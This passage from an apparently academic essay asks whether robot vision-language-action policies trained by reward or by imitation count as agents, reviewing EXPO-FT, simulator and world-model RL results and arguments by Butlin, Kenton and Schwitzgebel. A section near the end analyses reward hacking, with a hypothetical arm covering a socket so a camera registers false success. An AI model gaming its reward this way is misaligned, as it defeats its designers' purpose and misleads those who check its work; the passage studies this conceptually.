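Dong and colleagues tested EXPO-FT on eight real tasks. For each task, they first trained π0.5 on 10 to 40 demonstrations, then compared the resulting policy with EXPO-FT and with human-gated DAgger, which continues training by cloning human corrections. The table gives successes out of 30 attempts.

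| Task | Practice (minutes) | Demonstrations only | With DAgger | With EXPO-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a toy egg in a pan | 18 | 16 | 18 | 30 |
| Hang the first light bulb | 18 | 23 | 18 | 30 |
| Hang the second light bulb | 35 | 21 | 25 | 30 |
| Plug in the lights | 16 | 23 | 24 | 30 |
| Scoop candy | 20 | 22 | 28 | 30 |
| Pick up a cube | 14 | 22 | 26 | 30 |
| Put a flower in a bottle | 14 | 14 | 24 | 30 |
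| Pocket a pool ball | 18 | 23 | 14 | 30 |
| Average | 19.1 | 20.5 | 22.1 | 30 |

These are very strong results, but 30 successes in a row don't show that a robot never fails. One that fails one time in ten would still manage 30 in a row about 4% of the time. The difference between the two kinds of feedback is clearest on the pool task, where cloning corrections made the robot worse while practice with reward brought it to 30 out of 30. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap on such tasks to the difficulty of learning precise or fast movements by imitation.

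People still helped a good deal. They collected the demonstrations, put objects back between many of the attempts, and took over with a hand controller when the robot went wrong. They intervened less as training went on, and eventually not at all. When Dong and colleagues trained the robot without any interventions on cube picking and egg flipping, it still reached 30 out of 30 but needed substantially more practice.

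The comparison with DAgger does not show how much the critic and the edit network added beyond simple filtering, because DAgger learned from demonstrations and corrections but not from the robot's own successful attempts. A policy that also cloned those successes would have been a better baseline for measuring this.

### Reacting to moving objects

The scene may change while a VLA computes its next movement. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, September 2026) adapts EXPO-FT to this problem. The VLA prepares its proposals from an older image while the robot is still moving. The edit network then adjusts them using the newest image, and the critic picks one. On three of the four tasks, Dong and colleagues lengthened the delay from 67 to about 167 milliseconds (five control steps) to simulate a larger model or a slower computer.

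The robot practiced each task for at most ten minutes. Nobody corrected it during training, although a person reset some scenes. The "adjusted" clone in the table learned by imitation to continue smoothly from movements already under way.

| Task | Ordinary clone | Clone adjusted for delay | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a block off a rotating plate | 19/30 | 22/30 | 30/30 |
| Balance a ball on a plate | 8/30 | 12/30 | 28/30 |
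| Take an object from a moving arm | 10/30 | 22/30 | 30/30 |
| Kick a ball past a moving defender | 13/30 | 16/30 | 28/30 |
| Average | 12.5/30 | 18/30 | 29/30 |

The paper's headline rise from 42% to 97% uses the ordinary clone as its baseline. But RL training started from an adjusted clone, so the gain from practice is better measured from 18 out of 30, or 60%. The comparison also favors RL on two tasks, because the edit network and the critic received information that was missing from the VLA's input. They received the ball's position and speed in the balancing task and the defender's in the kicking task. RL had no such advantage on the other two tasks, where the robot still improved from 22 out of 30 to 30 out of 30.

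Dong and colleagues also removed the arm's height from the critic's input in the balancing task. The height drifted steadily during each attempt, so the critic might have used it to base its estimates on elapsed time instead of on the ball. A network that learns from reward can also pick up a misleading cue, similar to causal confusion in cloning, and designers may have to remove that cue.

### Practice in simulators and imagined scenes

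A simulator costs little to run and can give partial rewards that would be hard to measure on a real robot. Shi and colleagues, for example, gave a simulated arm some reward for approaching a drawer handle and more as the drawer opened. But success in the simulator may not carry over to a real robot. When neither stage of training included real demonstrations, their π0.5 policy succeeded in only 6.3% of real pick-and-place attempts.

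A learned world model replaces the programmed physics with a network that predicts the next camera images from the robot's movements. Wang and colleagues trained one on other robot datasets and then on about four hours of unscripted play, in which a person used the arm to move objects around a table. For each new task, they gave a VLA three demonstrations and then trained it with GRPO entirely inside the world model. A frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, classified each generated video as a success or failure. On the real arm, average success over four tasks rose from 50.0% to 71.7%, with 30 attempts per task. Successes at putting a spoon in a bowl rose from 11 to 20, but successes at stacking blocks rose only from 12 to 15.

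Practice in a world model can reward a policy for successes that would not happen in reality. For example, the predicted video might show a block settling on another when a real block would have fallen. Wang and colleagues therefore replayed the movements of each apparent success in the world model with different random noise, and discarded the attempt if Qwen3-VL judged the second video a failure. In simulated tests, average success was 43.4% before RL, 49.4% after RL without this check, and 52.3% with it. On tasks with unfamiliar objects, where the world model's predictions were worst, RL raised success only from 46.4% to 47.2%.

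The source of the reward mattered even more. When Wang and colleagues replaced Qwen3-VL with a success detector trained on one demonstration per task, RL reduced average success from 43.4% to 31.7%. The detector misjudged the imagined videos, so the policy learned from incorrect rewards.

None of these settings rules out agency as AE-1 describes it, because the indicator doesn't require effects on the outside world. In a world model, the policy's actions still change its next inputs, even though no real object moves.

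### One model trained both ways

The EXPO-FT tests measure a whole system, including its critic, edits and human help. Isolating what reward adds to imitation requires training the same model with and without reward. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier study of this question. Shi and colleagues cite it as evidence that RL in simulation can help VLAs generalize, and they reuse its PPO procedure for OpenVLA. SimpleVLA-RL belongs to the same line of work. Shi and colleagues' own method keeps training the policy on real demonstrations while it practises in a simulator, and they tested the resulting policies on a real arm.

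They first trained OpenVLA and π0.5 by cloning on 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task, together with 1,000 simulated ones that a program had generated from the real recordings. The RL version then practised in the simulator with this loss:

L = L_RL + β L_clone

L_clone is the cloning loss on the real demonstrations, and β is its weight. This loss keeps the policy close to what works on the real robot while the policy learns from reward in the simulator. When Shi and colleagues removed the loss, success on the real robot fell substantially. The table shows success on the real robot before and after the RL stage.

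| Task (real attempts) | OpenVLA, cloned | OpenVLA, with RL | π0.5, cloned | π0.5, with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place (64) | 23.4% | 57.8% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Push the named cube (60) | 51.7% | 68.3% | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| Open a drawer (20) | 0% | 35.0% | 10.0% | 65.0% |
| Close a drawer (20) | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Average of tasks | 40.0% | 64.0% | 45.9% | 66.1% |

RL improved both models on every task, but by very different amounts. Opening the drawer improved most. For π0.5, closing it went from 19 successes to 20, which could easily be chance. That model also remained weak at pushing the correct cube, with a success rate of 18.3%. The arm had three cubes in front of it, so a robot that reliably pushed one at random would have succeeded about a third of the time. The task closest to the plug example was inserting a square peg into a slightly wider hole, where RL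 raised π0.5's success rate from 32.5% to only 42.5%.

Each figure comes from a single trained policy tested in two sessions, so the comparison can't show how much the results would vary if Shi and colleagues repeated the training.

The RL version also had more simulated experience than the cloned one, and of a different kind. To control for this on the drawer-opening task, Shi and colleagues used an RL-trained policy to generate about 160,000 steps of simulated data, roughly the amount used in the RL method. A π0.5 policy that cloned this data along with the real demonstrations succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 65% for RL. In a similar test on pick and place, cloning an RL expert reached 75.0%, compared with 81.3% for RL and 68.8% for ordinary cloning. Better data therefore accounted for about half of the gain on pick and place and much less on drawer opening.

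This experiment is close to Butlin's case of a network trained by supervised learning to mimic an RL system. Butlin does not count such a network as an agent. In this experiment, the mimic also behaved differently from the original, probably because the RL policy kept training in the situations its own latest movements led to, while the mimic trained only on a fixed set of recordings.

RL mostly took computing time. For the drawer-opening task, generating the simulated demonstrations took 1.5 hours on one graphics card, and RL took another 9.4 hours on two H100s. Building the simulator took about one working day, shared across the four tasks, while collecting 200 real demonstrations took about two working days. With 20 real demonstrations, the RL policy did better than a policy trained by cloning all 200 without simulated data.

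### Strategies that nobody demonstrated

A policy's success rate may rise because it makes the demonstrator's movements more consistently or because it finds another way to do the task, and the success rate alone doesn't show which happened. SimpleVLA-RL reports an example of the second, a pushing strategy that did not appear in the demonstrations.

A strategy like this is good evidence that the results of the policy's actions shaped its behavior. If every demonstration for a task shows a person lifting an object into place, the cloning loss favors lifting. A reward for getting the object into place is the same whether the robot lifts or pushes it, so pushing can replace lifting if it succeeds more often, even though no one demonstrated it.

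The push may not be new, because a pretrained VLA has learned from many other recordings and may have copied pushing from a different task. To call the push new, researchers would need to search the whole training set, not just the demonstrations for this task. They could also run the cloned policy thousands of times from the same starting positions and see whether it ever pushed.

EXPO-FT is a more modest example. Dong and colleagues found that episodes became shorter as training continued, although the detector gave slow and fast successes the same reward. The discount factor may explain this. At 0.99 per step, a success 100 steps away is worth 0.37 and one 50 steps away is worth 0.61, so the critic assigns higher values to movements that finish sooner. However, fewer fumbles would also shorten episodes, and the robot may only have become as quick as the person who demonstrated the task.

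### Does RL only sharpen imitation?

A skeptic can argue that RL mostly selects the best of the movements a policy learned by imitation. The policy explores by varying those movements, and if no variation ever succeeds, a success-or-failure reward provides no learning signal. In GRPO, for example, the advantages are all zero when every attempt in a group fails.

This is a serious worry for policies that rarely succeed. A policy with a 1% success rate has only a 7.7% chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts, compared with 98.3% for a policy with a 40% success rate. Before starting RL, Dong and colleagues trained their policies by imitation to a success rate of about 40%, or about 30% in the real-time study. Shi and colleagues started RL on a pretrained π0.5 without first training it on the task. Its success rate was still close to zero in the simulator after several million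 steps, and it never succeeded on the real arm.

DSRL can only select among movements the VLA could already make, so it provides a useful test of the strong version of the claim. On the four tasks where Dong and colleagues compared it with EXPO-FT, the cloned policy averaged 18.8 successes out of 30, DSRL 19, and EXPO-FT 30. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have required movements outside the clone's usual range. However, EXPO-FT also used human corrections and continued to train the VLA, which may explain some of the difference. In the real-time study, where nobody made corrections, a version of DSRL adjusted for delay averaged 20 out of 30 and the edited system averaged 29.

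Imitation is also less necessary than the failed π0.5 run suggests. When Dong and colleagues started EXPO-FT with a randomly initialized VLA, it still reached 30 out of 30, though more slowly. The skill therefore need not be in the policy before practice starts, but a robot may still need human examples to learn such tasks, since demonstrations were part of the usual EXPO-FT recipe.

Partial rewards offer another way around the problem. OpenVLA failed all 20 real attempts to open the drawer after cloning and succeeded in seven after RL in simulation. A person had to design the rewards, which gave credit for reaching the handle and for how far the drawer opened, so the policy could improve before it had ever finished the task.

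Even if RL only sharpened imitation, that would not settle the question of agency, because Butlin's condition concerns why a system produces an output, not where the output first came from. Suppose a cloned arm puts down a slanted plug 30% of the time, as its demonstrators did, and practice raises this to 90% because the attempts that included it succeeded. The arm did not invent the movement, just as the bird in Dretske's theory did not invent pecking, but it now makes the movement so often because doing so helps it succeed later.

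The objection does limit how much of the robot's behavior reward can explain. If the arm carries the plug exactly as it did before practice, the demonstrations may still best explain that movement. A robot could meet Butlin's conditions because of a few corrected movements, even if it learned most of its behavior by imitating people.

### When only part of the system learned from reward

The checklist gives mostly the same answers for all these methods. They differ in which part of the system the answers apply to.

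| Question | Policy gradient on a VLA | EXPO-FT | Small network on a frozen VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is in the feedback? | Reward | Reward, plus the recorded movements that the VLA copies | Reward |
| Do its outputs change what it senses next during training? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does training measure success over an episode? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How does a later result change an earlier output? | Through the attempt's advantage or a value function | The critic passes credit back and guides the edits | The critic guides the small network |
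| Did the system learn the connection between output and result? | Yes, in the weights that reward changed | Yes, mainly in the critic and edit network | Yes, but only in the added networks |
| Whose attempts produced the feedback? | The policy's | The combined system's, with people's corrections in some studies | The combined system's |
| Can its goals conflict? | Hardly, with one reward for one task | Hardly | Hardly |

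The pool task comes closest to a conflict of goals, since the robot had to pocket the black ball and keep the cue ball out. But a single yes-or-no reward covered both goals, so the robot had no separate priorities whose balance could change. All these methods can satisfy the first part of AE-1 while falling well short of the more demanding part.

When a policy gradient changes the VLA, we can naturally say that the policy learned to pursue the goal. The frozen VLA in the last column is harder to classify. On its own, it is a behavioral clone, which Butlin would not count as an agent. The added network can only make small changes to the movements the VLA proposes, so it isn't a plausible robot policy on its own.

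One answer is to treat the added networks as the agent and the VLA as part of their environment. The networks receive the VLA's proposed actions as input, just as they receive camera images, and learn which changes to those actions lead to success. Abel and colleagues would say that this is one of several boundaries an observer could draw. It would give agency to a network that could barely move the arm without the VLA.

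The evidence makes more sense if we treat the whole system as the agent. The reward depends on the movement the robot carries out, and both networks contribute to that movement. Butlin's explanation of the regrasp also applied to the whole arm. People have parts that don't learn from reward too, but we still say that the whole person acts.

Another feature of EXPO-FT that favors this answer is that its critic continues to choose among the sixteen chunks after training ends. The system therefore selects each movement by an estimate of later success, which is close to the literal wording of AE-1. A VLA trained with PPO or RECAP no longer uses its value function after training, so whatever it learned about success has to be in its weights.

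How much the added network changes the robot's behavior matters more than its size. An engineer could test this by disconnecting the edit network and the critic. If the arm behaved almost as before, the demonstrations would still explain nearly everything it did. But if it stopped regrasping slanted plugs, the reward-trained parts would explain the choice to regrasp, even though the VLA supplied most of the movement.

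## Whether imitation borrows agency from the demonstrators

When a robot arm trained by imitation puts down a slanted plug and grips it again, the movement is useful because a straight plug goes into the socket far more often. But the arm is copying a demonstrator who regrasped the plug for that reason. A skeptic can therefore say that the arm has no aim of its own and only repeats movements that served the demonstrator's aim.

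### The argument about the mimic

Butlin states this charge precisely in replying to an argument that agency doesn't require RL. If engineers know which movement an RL system makes in each situation, they can use supervised learning to train another network to make the same movements. The two systems then behave alike, so it can seem arbitrary to call only one of them an agent.

Butlin thinks the copy is not an agent. With a human demonstrator in place of the RL system, his reasoning applies to the plug as follows:

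1. The demonstrator regrasps a slanted plug because this makes it easier to seat the plug later.
2. Cloning adjusts the arm's weights to match the demonstrator's movement, whatever happened to the plug afterward.
3. The usefulness of regrasping therefore explains the arm's movement only by explaining why the recordings contain it.
4. An output is an action only if the learning that produced it was itself sensitive to this kind of usefulness.
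5. So the arm's regrasp is not an action, and an arm that learned everything this way is not an agent.

Most of the dispute is about step 4. Butlin grants that in one sense the mimic produces its outputs for their instrumental value, since that value explains why its source produced them. Dretske's conditions exclude neither the mimic nor AlexNet. But Butlin says the mimic lacks a learning process that responds to what leads to what, whereas an RL algorithm has this sensitivity built in. He considers talk of instrumental value in the mimic's case merely an "interpretative gloss" on the function that the network copies.

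Imitation is like photocopying a proof. The proof's validity may explain why someone copied it, but the machine would have copied an invalid proof just as well. An opponent can answer that the usefulness of regrasping still causes the arm to regrasp, by way of the demonstrator. Why should it matter that the cause works through another person? Butlin's argument would be more convincing if this indirect route made a difference that an engineer could measure.

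### Changing the socket

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents in a way that suggests such a measurement. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock may block a pipe perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximizing firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

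Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so 25% of the time the mouse slips the opposite way from the one it intended. If it heads right, its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it heads left, its chance is 30%. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned this from repeated trials will start heading left.

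The mouse needs a chance to learn about the new ice, so Kenton and colleagues distinguish a change that lasts through all the trials from one made in a single trial after learning has finished. They apply the definition to thermostats and RL systems. Extending it to behavior cloning goes beyond those examples.

Suppose an engineer replaces the smooth socket on the bench with a stiff one. The arm can push the plug straight in or rock it from side to side while pushing. These success rates are invented:

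| Movement | Smooth socket | Stiff socket |
|---|---|---|
| Push straight | 95% | 30% |
| Rock while pushing | 90% | 85% |

The demonstrators made their recordings with the smooth socket and pushed straight 90% of the time. If the engineer trains a new clone on the same recordings, it will also push straight 90% of the time, although pushing straight usually fails with the stiff socket. The clone changes only if people try the stiff socket, work out that rocking helps, and record new demonstrations. An arm that practises with the stiff socket and gets a reward for each seated plug can learn to rock without anyone telling it about the friction.

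Filtered cloning also passes this test, even though it trains with a cloning loss. If the arm initially rocks 10% of the time and copies only its own successes, it rocks 24% of the time after one round, 47% after two and 72% after three. DAgger fails, or at least passes only with a person's help, because the expert has to supply the rocking movement.

This comparison is uneven, because an RL program that learned only from the old recordings would have no information about the stiff socket and would not adapt to it either. To make it even, the engineer could replay every recorded movement on the stiff socket and record what happened. The cloning program would get different pictures but the same movements as correct answers, so it would still favor pushing straight. The RL program would get the same movements with worse results, so it would lower its estimate of their value. The two methods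 therefore use evidence about results differently, even when they have the same evidence.

In this sense, a policy borrows its agency from someone if it can adapt to new effects of its actions only because that person adapts first. Kenton and colleagues similarly count a thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. If the heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, but designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently. By the same reasoning, the cloned arm and its demonstrators form a system that adapts.

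The test supports only part of Butlin's position. If the engineer freezes both arms before changing the socket, neither arm's policy changes. Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence for RL, counting the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces. Butlin counts the frozen policy as an agent because of how it acquired its movements.

The answer also depends on where an observer draws the agent's boundary. Kenton and colleagues analyze an RL system in which an actor chooses actions by following a critic's advice. If the world changes, the critic's estimates change first and the actor's choices change because of them, so the actor alone borrows agency much as the clone does. Together, the actor and critic steer toward reward. Treating the clone and its demonstrator as one agent is harder to justify, because the demonstrator is already an agent without the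 arm and has many purposes unconnected with plugs, while a critic exists only as part of the system it advises.

### People also learn by copying

People learn a great deal by imitation, and we still regard their actions as their own. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, gives the example of crossing a stream by stepping on the same stones as someone who got across with dry feet. A person who copies those steps is clearly acting.

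This shows that a copied movement can be an action, but it doesn't refute Butlin, whose argument concerns systems that have *only* copied. The person at the stream copies in order to stay dry, and will try a different stone if the next one wobbles. Experience has also taught them when to copy and whom. If the same person copied someone's straight push and it failed on the stiff socket, they would soon try something else.

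Schwitzgebel also describes a child who hears an adult use a new word for a new object and repeats it. He thinks the child's utterance is best explained as a direct signal of the child's own knowledge of what the object is. Children also find out what their own words and movements achieve while they are learning to copy other people's. A robot that resembled a child in this respect would have to learn both from demonstrations and from its own results, as a policy does when engineers train it with behavior cloning and then RL. Butlin's view easily accommodates this case, because he says that RL systems become agents gradually, as learning from results comes to explain more of what they do.

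A counterexample would be an animal that learned only by copying but still seemed to be an agent. Children also learn from the results of what they do, so our confidence that they are agents is little evidence about whether a policy trained only by imitation is one.

### Copies that outperform their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a system that only imitates people can outperform them. They trained networks to predict the next character in transcripts of human chess games from the website Lichess. One network learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, and others had rating limits of 1300 and 1500. None received rewards, the players' ratings or the rules of chess.

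The networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 in games against the chess engine Stockfish, but only when Zhang and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a network favors its most likely output. At the normal setting, a network that perfectly predicts the players it learned from plays like a random mixture of them, and Zhang and colleagues prove that such a mixture can't outperform the best player. At a temperature near zero, the network nearly always plays the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. Players make different blunders, so the vote removes many of them. By Stockfish's evaluation, the low-temperature moves raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average and by more than 5 in some positions.

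The plug example shows why this doesn't answer the charge. Suppose that regrasping a slanted plug succeeds 90% of the time and carrying on succeeds 20% of the time. If every demonstrator regrasps 60% of the time, each succeeds 62% of the time. A clone that always makes the most common movement regrasps every time and succeeds 90% of the time. But if the demonstrators regrasp only 40% of the time, they succeed 48% of the time, while the same clone always carries on and succeeds 20% of the time. The clone follows the majority whether or not the movement works, and in the first case the demonstrators' good sense produced that majority.

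Zhang and colleagues found that the network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them, probably because those players' moves were less varied. They also state that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two more ways for an imitator to outperform its sources. It can combine the skills of specialists if each mostly demonstrates their own specialty. It can also learn to combine different people's knowledge in new ways if the training data are varied enough. A robot arm could therefore combine one person's careful grip with another's quick insertion and do better than both. The paper's framework doesn't cover discovering new skills, where learning from results would be most useful. So an imitator that outperforms its sources has probably done more than replay recordings, but its performance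 is weak evidence that it has learned what its movements achieve.

### Copying the process as well as the behavior

Copying purposeful behavior may produce a purposeful process. A demonstrator who handles plugs in thousands of positions keeps track of the plug, the socket and the distance between them, and chooses movements that bring the plug closer to the socket rather than following a list of movements. For a network with limited capacity, doing something similar may be the easiest way to match all those movements. If so, the policy has learned some of the demonstrator's method as well as the movements it produced.

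Lampinen and colleagues' cloned network supports this reply, since it used its own experiments to exploit a causal link that no demonstration contained. Something similar could happen with the stiff socket if the demonstrators had worked with many sockets, always trying a straight push first and rocking the plug if it stuck. A clone with a memory of its attempts could learn this routine and use it on a socket unlike any in the recordings, adapting to the new friction without new demonstrations. A frozen RL policy with no memory, trained only on smooth sockets, might keep pushing straight.

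So a clone can pass a version of the causal test that an RL-trained policy fails. Whether this satisfies Kenton and colleagues' definition depends on what counts as a change of policy. The network's rule for turning a history of events into a movement stays fixed, but its rule for turning the present picture into a movement changes after a failed push. Kenton and colleagues accept that their method's results depend on which variables the modeler includes, so they could presumably allow either description.

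Butlin could say that the cloning process was still insensitive to results and would have produced a useless routine from useless demonstrations. That is true of the routine's origin, but the routine itself collects information about what the arm's movements do and uses it to choose better ones. "Borrowed" therefore seems the wrong word for this sort of clone's individual choices, though it may still fit its method of choosing. This argument does not apply to a clone with no memory or to one whose memory only stores where things are.

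### Judging from movement alone

Another response to the charge is to ignore training and ask whether a goal is the best description of what the arm does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, develop this idea mathematically. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behavior. A "device" explanation gives a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" explanation gives a goal that the outputs serve. Starting with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives:

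P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability that the agent explanations assign to the observed behavior, and M_d is the probability that the device explanations assign to it. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, and goals make the arm's movements four times as probable as simple rules do, the probability that the arm is an agent is 80%. The calculation can give more weight to explanations with shorter descriptions. Orseau and colleagues point out that AlphaGo's policy network can play Go well without searching ahead. Describing the network's weights would take far more space than stating its goal of winning.

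By this standard, a good clone could easily count as an agent. It brings plugs to the socket from many starting points, and the goal is a better guide to where the plug will end up than any short list of reactions. But the calculation would give the same result for an RL-trained arm that moved identically, so we can't use it to tell whether either one borrowed its goal. Kenton and colleagues object more generally that a method based on actual behavior may count systems that succeed by accident, such as the rock in the pipe, as agents.

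Humanlike behavior is also problematic as evidence of sentience when a system has learned from humans. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem. Researchers who study animals look for behavior that indicates sentience, but a system trained on records of people can reproduce such behavior because people display it, whether or not the system is sentient. The problem is most familiar from language models, whose training text is full of people describing their feelings.

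Movement can have the same weakness. Suppose the demonstrators hurried with the plug but slowed down whenever someone's hand was near the socket. A clone would learn to do the same, and an observer might think it was weighing speed against safety. Such a trade-off in an animal would suggest that the animal compares unlike needs, but in the clone it may show only that the demonstrators did. Behavior would therefore be especially likely to mislead an assessor deciding whether a cloned robot met the second part of AE-1, on competing goals.

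Schwitzgebel's mimicry argument is related but narrower. In his sense, a mimic has a visible feature because that feature resembles one in something else, and because of how an observer will respond to the resemblance. The viceroy butterfly resembles the toxic monarch, so birds leave it alone. Someone who knows the viceroy is a mimic can't infer from its wings that it is toxic, although it might be. Schwitzgebel argues that, similarly, the fluency of language models trained to produce humanlike text doesn't justify the usual inference to a conscious speaker, but doesn't show that they lack consciousness either.

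In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that we should assume sophisticated aliens are conscious, because otherwise humans would be implausibly lucky to have consciousness. They argue that this assumption does not apply to systems designed to mimic the superficial signs of consciousness.

Most cloned robot movements are ordinary imitation rather than mimicry under this definition. Engineers copy how a person inserts a plug because it gets the plug into the socket, and the arm would be just as useful in an empty room. The same robot can also be a mimic in the strict sense if it nods while its owner is talking, because its makers want the owner to take the nod as a sign of attention.

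A cloned arm's apparent agency is still suspect even though the arm has no audience. Schwitzgebel's argument rests on inference to the best explanation, and the best explanation for the arm's regrasping is still that its demonstrators regrasped. For the question of agency, that explanation matters more than whether the behavior was meant to impress anyone.

Behavior learned through reinforcement has a different explanation from behavior learned by imitation. Schwitzgebel exempts AlphaGo from the mimicry argument because it became good at Go by competing against itself, and he expects the exemption to extend to future systems shaped mainly by success at complex tasks in the world. In workshop slides, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) treat mimics that begin to evolve independently of their model as an intermediate case. A policy that engineers clone and then improve through practice seems to be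 a similar case. Even a full exemption would only remove a reason for distrust, and Schwitzgebel notes that few people think AlphaGo is conscious.

### Where robots' rewards come from

One could argue that RL also borrows agency, because people choose its goals, even though it doesn't copy their methods as imitation does. The arm that practised with the stiff socket found its own way to insert the plug, but somebody else chose to reward insertion. If its owners now wanted plugs left beside the socket, the arm would keep learning to insert them until an engineer changed the reward.

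How much agency RL borrows depends partly on where the reward comes from. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the rewards used for VLAs into two main groups. Some come directly from the environment, usually a simulator, which has exact information about every object, unlike a real robot. Others come from models that estimate whether an attempt succeeded, how far it has progressed or how close it is to the desired result. RoboReward, for example, is a learned reward model for robots. A real robot's reward can also come from a sensor or a person's verdict.

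| Source of the reward | Example | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Partial rewards for opening a drawer | The rule for each reward |
| Sensor or simple detector | A string of lights coming on | The choice of what to detect |
| Human judgment | Success labels for π\*0.6 | A verdict on every attempt |
| Vision-language model | Qwen3-VL judging imagined videos | The question, and much of the data behind the model's answers |
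| Match with demonstrations | LifeLong-RFT, from Liu and colleagues | The correct movements |

LifeLong-RFT uses an RL algorithm, but its policy still borrows its means from the demonstrators. For each recorded situation, the policy produces a group of possible movement chunks, and GRPO trains the policy toward the ones with the highest reward. The reward measures agreement with the demonstration. One part is the share of movement tokens that match the recorded ones, so if both chunks have ten tokens and six match, the score is 0.6. A second part falls exponentially as the predicted positions get further from the recorded ones, and a third checks that the output has a valid format.

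The robot never carries out these movements during this training, so nothing about the socket can affect the reward. An arm trained this way would fail the friction test just as a clone does. Yet this kind of training can evidently make a robot more successful, even though the robot doesn't learn from its own successes. Liu and colleagues report a 22% gain in average success over supervised fine-tuning when a policy had to learn a series of simulated tasks without forgetting earlier ones.

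### Following the signal

The other rewards in the table depend on results but may measure them incorrectly. A policy is reward hacking when it exploits such an error to get more reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Liu and colleagues consider learned reward models highly vulnerable to this because they make mistakes, especially in unfamiliar situations.

A camera that checks whether the plug is in might register success whenever the socket's opening disappears from view. The arm could then learn to lay the plug across the opening. No demonstrator did this and no engineer wanted it, so the only explanation for the movement is that it led to reward.

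This makes reward hacking useful evidence against the idea that an RL policy simply carries out its designers' aims. The arm that put the plug across the opening could not have borrowed that strategy from anyone. Doing the wrong thing would not be enough evidence by itself, because a policy cloned from a demonstrator who misunderstood the job would also do the wrong thing, and the misunderstanding would be the demonstrator's.

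Kenton and colleagues' method is one way to identify what such a training process aims at. They separate a variable from its later effects and check whether the system still adapts when the variable changes. Here, the engineer would make the camera's reading independent of whether the plug was seated, then change which pushes seat the plug. If training no longer responded to that change, seating the plug had been only a means to a good reading. Ordinary RL would presumably stop responding, because the program receives no information about success except the reading.

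Wang and colleagues' policy got worse when it practised with a poor success detector, but this doesn't prove that it had learned to exploit the detector, because random errors in the reward can also make a policy worse. Clear evidence of reward hacking would be a rise in the detector's score while real success fell, preferably with a recognizable strategy that explains both.

Even then, the word "hacking" would suggest more than the result shows. A policy can learn to cover the socket without any idea of the engineer's intention or of cheating. It only needs to learn that one movement leads to more reward than another, as it would with a good detector.

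### Goals that somebody else designed

A reward that an engineer chose may still give the arm a goal of its own. Evolution settled that Dretske's bird would find red pellets tasty, but Dretske still counts its pecking as an action because the bird learned to do it. The engineer sets the arm's reward, much as evolution set the bird's, and the arm learns what to do through its own attempts.

Dretske would not have extended this to the arm, because he denied that anything artificial could be a product of learning. If he was wrong about that, his reason for crediting the bird applies to both the RL-trained arm and the arm cloned from demonstrations. His account would then defend the RL-trained arm without distinguishing it from the cloned one.

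Butlin has a narrower defense. He begins with the idea that a thing can acquire a purpose because its past effects helped it persist, but this isn't enough on its own. In a standard counterexample, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, yet poisoning people is not the leak's function. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Butlin holds that natural selection and learning from feedback are special because they can build complex abilities that reliably bring about their results.

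Butlin then partly reverses the objection from design. In all real cases, a capacity to learn comes from natural selection or a designer, so the capacity itself has a function. He thinks this should make us *more* confident that learning can create standards of success. The engineer who designed the arm's training program to keep whatever leads to more reward therefore made it possible for the arm to have a goal, rather than taking the goal away from it.

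The bird's inborn taste for certain foods is a closer comparison to the arm than a trained dog is. Although a dog's trainer chooses both the trick and the treat, the dog liked treats before training, so it learned a new means to an end it already had. The arm had no such end, so the reward had to supply one. The bird's case suggests that an end can belong to a creature that never chose it.

Getting its goals from people still limits what the arm can do. A bird that is full may stop eating and look for water, but the arm's reward for seating plugs stays the same however many it has seated. When people want the arm to do something else, they have to change the reward. This doesn't affect the first part of AE-1, because learning to pursue a goal doesn't require having chosen it. But it counts against the arm on the second part, which concerns competing goals.

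## Whether training history or present computation decides

A robot arm trained with rewards may have learned to regrasp slanted plugs but learn nothing from a plug it drops once deployed. The weights of π\*0.6, for example, are frozen between rounds of training. AE-1's wording, "learning from feedback", leaves open whether learning that ended before the robot was deployed counts.

### Agency after training ends

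Butlin considers two ways to classify a system whose training has stopped. On the first, an agent is anything that can learn to produce outputs for their instrumental value. An untrained RL system that still moves at random would then already be an agent, and it would stop being one when engineers froze its weights after it had become good at the task. On the second, an agent is anything that performs actions, and an action is an output caused by a process that includes learning sensitive to instrumental value. The untrained system is then not yet an agent, but the frozen one is, because its past practice still explains why it regrasps.

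He finds the first option somewhat attractive but prefers the second, for two reasons. First, agents can succeed or fail by the standard of their own goals, and he thinks a system's history sets that standard. Second, a theory of agency needs a theory of action anyway, since not everything an agent does is an action. If a motor overheats and the gripper sags, the arm has not acted, and its ability to learn doesn't explain why the sagging isn't an action.

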